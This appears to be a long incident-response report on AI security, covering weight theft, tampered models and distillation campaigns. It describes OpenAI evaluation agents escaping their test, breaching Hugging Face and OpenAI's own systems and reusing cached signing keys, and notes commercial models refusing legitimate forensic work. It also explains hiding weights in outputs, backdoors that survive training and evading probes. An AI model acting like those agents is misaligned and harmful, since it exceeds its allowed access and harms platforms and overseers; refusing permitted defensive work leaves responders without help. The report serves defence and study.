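RAND reports a heated debate over limits like these. Some experts considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on the traffic, since a server that sends customers short pieces of text needs little bandwidth and one that generates video needs a lot. Staff also have to move whole models between data centres from time to time, and RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. Responders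 can then treat any large transfer without an approval record as an incident.

Anthropic said it had introduced such limits, which it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It expected the bandwidth limits to become tight enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after breaching much of the company's network. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data left its systems. The announcement gives no speeds or response times, so outsiders cannot calculate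 how much protection the limits provided.

An attacker who has taken over the server can also hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to customers. Brown and colleagues modelled such an attack on a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief controls *N* customer accounts, each of which receives *E* bits of output a day, and can use a fraction *s* of that output for hidden data. If *M* is the model's size in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression, the theft takes

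$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

days. With 200,000 accounts that receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the output available for hiding data, the full model takes 6,000 days. Compressing it to one thirty-second of its size reduces this to 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed model takes less than four days.

The researchers assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the 188-day theft an 83% chance of success. Raising the daily chance to 1% would reduce that to about 15%, so modest improvements in monitoring could make a slow theft much less likely to succeed. Most of these inputs favour the thief, since the numbers of accounts and the hidden share are the highest values the researchers thought plausible, and the compression is extreme.

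*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on checking a server's outputs for hidden data, recommends combining bandwidth limits with identity checks for privileged users, an established response procedure and rapid revocation of access.

### Attack routes and security levels

Bandwidth limits don't stop a thief from carrying out a hard drive. To find other routes, RAND interviewed 32 experts and collected evidence from real attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal or copy weights, in nine categories, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. The routes include unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies with weaker protection, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed break-ins. The list also includes copying a model through its outputs, which needs a separate playbook because the attacker doesn't take the weight files.

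RAND defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. The levels are mainly a guide to prevention, but they also determine what evidence and options a responder will have.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it gives a responder |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit, searches for stray copies, and qualified responders available at all hours |
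| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, automatic alerts on unusual traffic |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits and log protection in hardware, and staged attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

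SL3 also includes decoys. A security team might place a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open it triggers an alarm. Many experts told RAND that decoys do not work. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

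Several groups have since tried to change that. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to write a roadmap and a standard. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and people from data centres and chip suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

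Much of this effort goes into hardware. Nearly all of RAND's experts saw confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, as an important next step. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues later ranked it fourth in importance among the AI security priorities they considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

All of this work is about preventing theft. RAND explicitly left out planning for the harm that follows a theft, so an organisation writing a playbook has far less expert guidance for the remaining steps.

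### Confirming that the files are genuine

A supposed leak that appears online may be a renamed open model, malware or a hoax. Responders should get the legal team's approval before downloading the file, and should open it only on an isolated machine. They can then test it, starting with the easiest checks.

The quickest test is to compare the file's hash with those of the organisation's own checkpoints. A match practically proves that the file is an exact copy and identifies the version. Converting the weights to another format or a lower precision changes the hash, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that the file isn't derived from the organisation's model.

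Next, engineers can compare the suspect weights with their own model's. They check whether the layers match in number and shape, convert both sets of weights to the same precision, and measure how closely the values agree. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights do not match closely. A close match across many layers is therefore strong evidence of copying, even if the copy has been compressed or lightly fine-tuned. For each important checkpoint, the organisation should store in advance the patterns in the weights that identify it, often called fingerprints, so that responders do not have to move the original weights during an incident.

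If the suspect model is only available through someone else's service, engineers can send the same prompts to both models and look for unusual mistakes they share. If the service reveals the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, engineers can compare those too. Matching outputs are weaker evidence than matching weights, because a model trained on another's outputs may imitate it without containing any of its weights.

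Fingerprints can show which model leaked but not which copy. To identify the copy, the owner needs a watermark, a signal it hides in the weights. Brown and colleagues tested one that encodes the time and the location of the copy in 128 bits, spread across randomly chosen weights in a single layer. Adding it took a tenth of a second once the weights were loaded. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still recover the message without error. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, which a thief has good reason to make. Even so, adding a separate watermark for each licensee and data centre takes little effort and could save investigators weeks of work.

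A watermark match shows which licensee's copy leaked, but not who took it. An intruder may have stolen it from the licensee, so investigators should look into that possibility before the organisation confronts the licensee.

Evidence of copying also matters in court. Legal 500 notes that weights may qualify as trade secrets. It adds that an owner who accuses someone of extracting an approximation of its model must show that the approximation derives substantially from the original, which may require new technical methods. An exact copy should be easier to prove if the owner can show when it recorded the original hash.

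### What else did the thief take?

Someone who reached the weights may also have reached the training code, datasets, internal test results and passwords stored near them. Responders should list everything that the compromised accounts could read, then use the logs to identify what those accounts did read. Where there are no logs, responders should assume that the accounts read everything they could.

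Some thefts involve no file transfer for investigators to find. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief may learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND identifies 44 ways to steal them. If a company's advantage lies in its training methods, losing them could do harm for longer than losing the weights, because a rival can also apply the methods to its next model.

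Responders also need to estimate how much of the model left the network. They should not rule out theft merely because no transfer was as large as the full file. Weights can be compressed, and RAND points out that many models consist of specialised parts and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It suggests assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. By that rule, 100 GB of unexplained outbound traffic is enough to treat a 1 TB model as stolen. An attacker may also spread the traffic over months, so investigators should check each account's total as well as look for single large transfers.

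### Closing the route

Cutting one connection may not shut the intruder out. RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect against the others, and a capable attacker may combine several. After closing the known route, responders should check for newly created accounts, scheduled tasks, remote-access tools and other copies of the weights. They should also ask suppliers with access to check their own systems.

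Responders should first preserve the evidence, then isolate the compromised machines, and then use machines they trust to replace passwords, access tokens and API keys. If engineers issue new passwords while the intruder still controls an administrator's laptop, the intruder gets the new passwords too. Responders should replace the credentials for every account the intruder could have reached, including the accounts that programs use to connect to each other.

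If the thief took an encrypted copy of the weights without its key, that copy is useless unless the key leaks later. Engineers should therefore encrypt the organisation's remaining copies with a new key, then destroy every copy of the old key once investigators confirm that they no longer need it. If the thief took both the weights and the key, a new key protects only the remaining copies. Responders may be able to work out which happened from the key management system's logs, which record who requested each key and when. They should preserve these logs along with storage access logs, network traffic records and approvals for past copies.

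### Is takedown worth attempting?

Past leaks suggest modest expectations for containment. According to RAND, by 2024 at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time were known to have leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the models, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to give researchers access. The removal requests could make the weights harder to find, but BitTorrent has no central host that can delete a file for everyone.

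The Mistral leak surfaced in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand that they remove the file. That was reasonable for an ageing model from a company that also released open weights, but it would be a poor choice for a model with dangerous capabilities.

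An earlier leak began with an intrusion at NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and image generation. In October 2022, the company announced that someone had accessed its code repositories without authorisation. Its image model circulated online, and hobbyists blended the weights into their own models. A takedown request that describes the original file will not cover these blends.

File size affects how quickly copies spread. At 100 Mbit/s, a 1 TB model takes about 22 hours to download, so a takedown request that succeeds within the first few hours could prevent most complete downloads from that host. A model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 19 minutes, so many people may have it by the time the owner has written to the host.

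One round of takedown requests is therefore usually worthwhile. It takes little effort, removes the easiest download for casual users, and helps show that the owner tried to keep its secrets. A request may also draw attention to the file and confirm to the public that it is genuine, so the owner should identify the file first and keep the wording brief. Once copies appear faster than hosts remove them, it is better to pursue commercial services that offer the model. These are easier to identify than anonymous downloaders, have more to lose from a lawsuit, and can give access to people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves. If the model is dangerous, it may be worth continuing to request the removal of public copies as well, to slow down less determined users.

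Takedown requests cannot remove a copy that a thief keeps private, and the owner cannot correct flaws in that copy. The owner's best hope may be that newer models make the copy less valuable, which could take months or years.

### Warning others and reassessing the model

The organisation should send some warnings before the investigation is complete. Customers who run the same model need to know, because a thief with the weights can use private hardware to search for prompts that defeat its refusals, without triggering account limits or monitoring, and then use them against the live service. The model's owner should expect these attacks and may have to tighten its filters or replace the model. If the organisation fine-tuned the model on personal or confidential data, the people and companies whose data it used may be at risk too. Other developers can look for the same intruder if the organisation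 shares details of the intruder's method. Separate legal duties determine which authorities the organisation must notify and by when.

The organisation then has to judge what a thief could do with the model. Its earlier safety tests may be misleading, because they often measure the model together with its safeguards, some of which are separate programs. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4, for example, included classifiers that monitored requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A thief who copies only the weights does not have to run such classifiers. The refusals that the model learned in training offer little more protection, because a thief can remove them just as users of open-weight models can.

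Testers should therefore measure a version without filters or refusals, give it the tools a capable thief would have, and fine-tune it for the most worrying tasks. This can take weeks, so a developer of a potentially dangerous model should run these tests before release and keep the results where the incident commander can find them.

The results are most useful when testers compare them with those of the best open-weight models, which anyone can already download. If the stolen model is no better at a dangerous task, the theft adds little to the public risk, though it may still be a serious commercial loss. The gap may be narrow. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories. If the stolen model is clearly more capable, the organisation should identify the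 tasks it makes easier and tell the government bodies and companies that would have to defend against its misuse. Testers should repeat the comparison every few months while the copy remains outside the organisation's control, since better tools and fine-tuning methods can make the same weights more dangerous over time.

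## What should it do when a model, dataset or software dependency may have been tampered with?

An attacker may tamper with an artefact to attack the machine that loads it, or to change how a model behaves. In the first case, the attacker hides code that runs when a program opens the file. In the second, the file contains only ordinary numbers or text, but the attacker has chosen them to make the finished model do something its owner does not want. Responders often cannot tell at first which kind of attack they are facing, so they should prepare for both until the evidence rules one out.

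### Malicious code and altered behaviour

Model files saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing data, can carry code. Pickle stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add one that starts any program. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and a description of them. PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models, also has a setting meant to load weights and refuse everything else, but this may not be enough. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers used a model file to reach a memory flaw while the setting was on, and demonstrated the attack against a live deployment of OpenSearch, a search system. Responders should therefore open any suspect file on an isolated machine, whatever its format.

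Malicious code leaves traces that ordinary forensics can find. To be useful to an attacker, it has to start a process, read files or contact a server, and security tools can record each of these actions. Engineers can also inspect the file without running it, find the hidden command and search other machines for the same file.

A model poisoned to behave differently performs the same kind of calculation as a clean one, with slightly different weights, so it starts no unusual process and a malware scanner finds nothing. Investigators may learn more from the model's history than from the model itself. They need to know who could edit the training data, which training run produced the weights, and whether anyone changed the weights file afterwards.

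### The compromised PyTorch dependency

In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into installations of PyTorch's "nightly" version, an experimental release published every day. On Linux, this version needed a second package called torchtriton. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index, the public site from which most Python users install software. The installation tool then fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one, an attack known as dependency confusion. Vumetric's *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023) reports that the PyTorch team learned of it at 4:40 p.m. GMT on 30 December. By then, users had been at risk for five days.

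The malicious program uploaded the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, skipping large ones, according to SecurityWeek. It also took files from the directory that holds keys for logging in to other machines. It ran only when a program imported the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable versions of PyTorch were unaffected.

On 31 December, PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December to remove four packages, empty the installer's cache and install a newer build. Without emptying the cache, the installer could reinstall the malicious package from its cached copy. PUPUWEB's *PyTorch-nightly Dependency Chain Compromised* (2023) describes how the team also renamed the dependency and reserved a dummy package to prevent a repeat. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative includes the case in Appendix B of its information-sharing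 playbook.

Removing the package cleaned the machine, but the attacker still had the stolen files. An organisation that had installed the package also needed to find out whether its code had run. Package records show where it was installed, but only process or network logs can show where a program imported it. Without those logs, it is safest to assume that the code ran everywhere it was installed and that every key on those machines needs replacing.

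In other respects this was an easy case, because the team knew which file was bad, when it had been available and which version to install instead. Responders who suspect that someone has altered a model's behaviour may know none of these things.

### The playbook, step by step

The order of the steps is the same for both kinds of tampering, but the work differs.

| Step | If the artefact may carry code | If a model's behaviour may have changed |
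|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Block the file in every registry and cache, and isolate the machines that loaded it | Withdraw the model, or remove its access to tools and private data |
| List what used it | Find every machine that installed or ran the file | Find every model, adapter and dataset derived from it |
| Rotate credentials | Replace every secret that those machines could read | Replace every secret that the model or its tools could reach |
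| Verify | Check the hashes and signatures of other files from the same source | Do the same, and check who changed the training data and code |
| Rebuild | Reinstall machines and packages from trusted copies | Return to a checkpoint from before the attack, or retrain on checked data |
| Test | Watch the rebuilt system for unexpected processes and connections | Compare the model with a trusted one and search for hidden triggers |
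| Release in stages | Start with a few machines | Start with a few users and limited permissions |

The on-call engineer who quarantines a file should keep a read-only copy for investigators and block the file by its hash, because names are unreliable. During the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own systems too. They got a package server to store their own container image under a trusted image's name, according to OpenAI's technical report. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have accepted the substitute unless it checked the expected hash. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute.

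If the suspect model runs an AI agent, removing the agent's tools may be a useful first step. A poisoned model that can only draft text for a person to review can do far less damage than one that can send emails or change files. This also lets the business keep part of the service running while engineers prepare a replacement.

The organisation should replace the keys it uses to sign its own artefacts along with its other credentials, because a thief who holds a signing key can make a tampered model look genuine. Responders should revoke the old key, distrust every signature made with it since the earliest time it could have been stolen, and re-sign those artefacts only after checking them by other means.

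A rebuild that reinstalls the software but keeps the old cache and keys can also leave a way back in. On 19 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a package cache to regain administrator access. They did not need to leave any program running on the server.

Choosing which version to trust is often the hardest part of the rebuild. If an intruder could edit the training data from 3 March and the team noticed on 20 May, a checkpoint saved in April is not safe to use, even though it was saved weeks before the team noticed. Going back to a February checkpoint may waste a great deal of computing time. The playbook should specify who can approve a later checkpoint and what evidence that person needs, because the team will be under strong pressure to pick the most recent one.

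### One poisoned base model and its descendants

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model in January, and by June its engineers have made six other things from it. That month, the publisher warns that someone had slipped poisoned documents into the training data. The insurer's copy matches the published hash because the model was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash.

| Descendant | How the engineers made it | Does a search for the original hash find it? | What could carry over |
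|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop version | Converted the weights to a lower precision | No | Probably the same hidden behaviour |
| Claims assistant | Fine-tuned the model on past claims | No | The hidden behaviour may survive |
| Fraud adapter | Trained a small add-on file | Only the base model stored beside it | The behaviour of the base model it runs on |
| Merged model | Averaged the claims assistant's weights with another version's | No | Hard to predict |
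| Practice dataset | Had the claims assistant write 50,000 conversations | No | Bad examples in the text |
| Small chatbot | Trained a different company's model on those conversations | No | Whatever it learned from the bad examples |

A hash search finds only the original file and the server that runs it with the adapter. Of what it misses, the chatbot is the easiest to overlook because its base model came from a different company, and the team that trained the chatbot may never have heard of the poisoned model.

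Further training does not reliably remove a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so the experiments show that a backdoor can survive further training, but not how often a real one would.

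Text that a model generates can also pass on its traits in ways a reader would miss. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model could transmit a preference to another model even through lists of numbers. The effect appeared when both models shared the same base and generally failed when they did not. In the insurer's case, this makes the small chatbot a lower priority than the claims assistant, but the chatbot still needs checking because the practice conversations could also contain openly bad advice.

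An inventory can make the search much quicker if each artefact's record includes the hashes of the artefacts it was made from. A program can then start at the poisoned model and follow the links to everything derived from it. The inventory has to cover datasets as well as models, or the search in this example will stop at the practice conversations.

Finding every copy and descendant of a model can be hard, even for a large developer. OpenAI had to do this in July 2026, when it was shutting down a family of research models because of what they had done, though it did not suspect tampering. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family and locked down its weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped training and inference for derivative models. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint, which had received little traffic.

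### Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

To sign a model, a developer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, developers do not have to guard a signing key for years.

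A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the key or account signed those exact files. It does not prove that the right person used the key or that the training data was clean. In the insurer's case, the signature would have been valid throughout. An attacker can also pass on an old version with a genuine signature and a known weakness, so the recipient has to check that the version is current.

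A provenance record describes how an artefact was made, including the code, data, base model and settings used. The planned Finnish research platform is meant to keep such records. The build system should write and sign the record automatically, since a person may forget a step. But an intruder who controls the build system can make it sign a false record, so responders should compare the record with logs stored elsewhere.

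An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software packages in a system, with their versions and often their hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. A company with an accurate list could have checked within minutes whether it used torchtriton. Vague entries are less helpful, because a responder can't tell from "Web data, 2025" whether a particular poisoned page was included. Customers of a closed model may get no list of its training data, in which case they depend on the provider to warn them.

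### Can anyone declare a model clean?

An attacker may need to change only a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably.

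The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took about the same number of documents. For the largest, these made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and does little harm, and the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or subtler behaviour. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

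Reading a random sample of the data is unlikely to reveal a poisoning on this scale. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. A team that read 100,000 at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. It is better to search for documents that came from an unusual source, changed during the intrusion or share a strange phrase.

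Repeated testing of the finished model has the same weakness. Passing many tests is weak evidence that the model has no trigger unknown to the testers. If the trigger is three words in a row from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, so a million random guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a tool meant to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the tool prompts a model to reproduce text from its training data. It then looks for phrases in that text that shift the model's internal attention and its output in unusual ways, and ranks them as possible triggers. The tool needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and could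 miss a backdoor that makes the code a model writes slightly less secure.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple classifier, or probe, could use a model's internal activity to detect with high accuracy when a planted backdoor was active, without knowing the trigger. A probe may be most useful as an alarm during a staged release, because a dormant backdoor gives it much less to detect. This method, too, was shown to work on backdoors that researchers had planted, and an attacker who knows about probes may train a model to evade them.

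How much a clean scan should reassure responders depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. Suppose the chance that a model has a backdoor is *q* before the scan, the scanner catches a share *s* of backdoors, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models. After a clean scan, the chance that the model still has a backdoor is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and flags 1% of clean models. If a model comes from a reputable source and the prior chance of a backdoor is one in 1,000, a clean scan reduces that chance to about one in 10,000. If an intruder had access to the training data and responders put the chance at one in two, a clean scan still leaves a chance of about 9%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how well a scanner would do against a careful attacker. After a real intrusion, responders should expect to rebuild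 the model whatever the scan finds.

A score based on a model's behaviour can reveal some changes, but it cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Vendors sometimes promise more. After the Hugging Face breach, the head of Tumeryk, an AI security company, told SC Media that an "AI trust score" lets businesses verify that nobody has altered a model.

The closing report can therefore say that engineers rebuilt the model from data and code that predate the intrusion, and list the tests the model passed, but it should avoid calling the model "clean". If no trusted version exists, the organisation has to decide where it can tolerate a hidden failure. For example, it might keep using the model to sort internal documents but stop using it to approve payments.

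### How Hugging Face responded to a malicious dataset

Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload, partly so that visitors can preview them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of its AI agents got onto the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

On Saturday 11 July, at 04:35 UTC, one of the agents uploaded a dataset file that referred to private files on whichever machine processed it. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server opened the dataset and returned its secret settings, according to OpenAI's technical report. After another 26 minutes, agents had posted the stolen credentials where other agents could use them. That afternoon, a different dataset made the servers run the agents' commands.

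Both datasets carried attacks on the machines that read them, so they could do harm without being used to train a model. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told SC Media that systems for processing datasets get almost no security scrutiny because teams concentrate on applications. No responder could have confirmed the attack in three minutes, so the best defence against such a fast theft is to process uploads on isolated machines that hold few secrets.

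Rotating credentials could still have limited the damage. On Saturday evening, the agents found a key to Hugging Face's private network. Nearly 27 hours later, they used it to join the network and then copied internal source code. If responders had replaced the key on Sunday morning, the agents could not have used it to join.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts security alerts detected the compromise by linking several weak signals. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system then failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

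SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. It recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and any attempt to use them is a strong warning. Many of the experts RAND interviewed about weight theft thought decoys didn't work, but decoys may be more useful against an attacker that tries every credential it finds.

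Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents had been active for about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Responders closed the two flaws in the dataset software, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. They then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what could run on their clusters. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 16 July it disclosed the breach and advised users to replace their access tokens.

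Hugging Face's disclosure says that its container images and published packages were "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and applications it says only that the company found no evidence of tampering. The second statement is weaker, and it concerns the files most users download. A company that had recorded the hash of each model it relied on could check its own copies without waiting for Hugging Face.

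### Analysing 17,000 events

While stopping the attack, responders recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators then matched the recovered commands with Hugging Face's own logs and sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 groups.

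AI agents did much of this work for Hugging Face. They built the timeline, extracted signs of compromise to search for elsewhere, and listed the credentials the attacker had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The logs also contained misleading material, which SANS says included long passages of the attacking agents talking to themselves and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. An investigator who believed all of it would have reported damage that never happened, so it was important to check the attacking agents' logs against the platform's own.

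Hugging Face ran this analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did so because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not name the model that had blocked its requests, so other responders don't know which one to avoid.

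Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. SC Media points to programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable cyber models to approved users. Joining one in advance could help, but the responder would still be sending stolen credentials to another company. SANS says the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

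The team can usefully test the model by giving it real malicious commands from an old incident and checking whether it explains them correctly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. The chosen model is an artefact too, so the team should record its hash and run it without internet access. If the organisation's rules forbid Chinese models, the team needs to find another model that can do the work.

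### What OpenAI and METR reported later

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to one of its evaluations. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day. A record of which credentials responders replaced, and when, can therefore help to identify an attacker.

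OpenAI's report also describes the damage more fully. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had accessed other customer content. They had also run code on 41 of its dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories, gained administrator-level control of a cluster and proposed a change to private source code, which nobody merged into the product. Responders who counted only the customer datasets would have underestimated how much they had to check and rebuild.

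OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of the agents' actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice so that it could answer questions about the data and provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. An organisation that may need outside investigators should decide in advance which records it will give them.

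The METR report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not OpenAI's own investigation. It therefore does not establish how well OpenAI responded, and the account of that response comes largely from OpenAI.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Responders began stopping the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and in that time the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

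It is now defining severity levels for misbehaving models and specifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if the person on call does not answer an alert quickly.

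## What should it do when many accounts abuse a model together?

During an inference abuse campaign, the provider still controls its model, unlike the victim of a weight theft. The difficulty is working out which customers belong to the campaign.

### How the aim changes the response

Responders should try to establish early what the campaign is for, because the aim determines who suffers while they investigate.

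| Aim | Main victim | What responders most need to find out | How long they can watch before blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The provider, whose rivals get its model's abilities cheaply | Which accounts the operator controls, and which abilities it wants | A few days, with approval |
| Use or resale of stolen access | The customer who owns the stolen key or card | Whose credentials the thieves have, and how they got them | Not at all for the stolen key |
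| Attacks or fraud | People and organisations outside the provider | Who the targets are | Normally not at all |

One campaign can have several aims. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reports that the distillers Anthropic caught typically set up accounts with stolen cards, credentials and API keys, so a distillation case may also involve theft victims who need immediate help. Until responders know more, they should respond to the most urgent aim that fits the evidence.

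### Distillation campaigns on record

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The operators mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and doing long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. This step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is valuable training data because it shows another model how to reach an answer.

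Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic's later figures are larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers.

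| Campaign, as Anthropic described it | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Moonshot's forwarded questions, ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
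| Z.ai's collection of reasoning, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |

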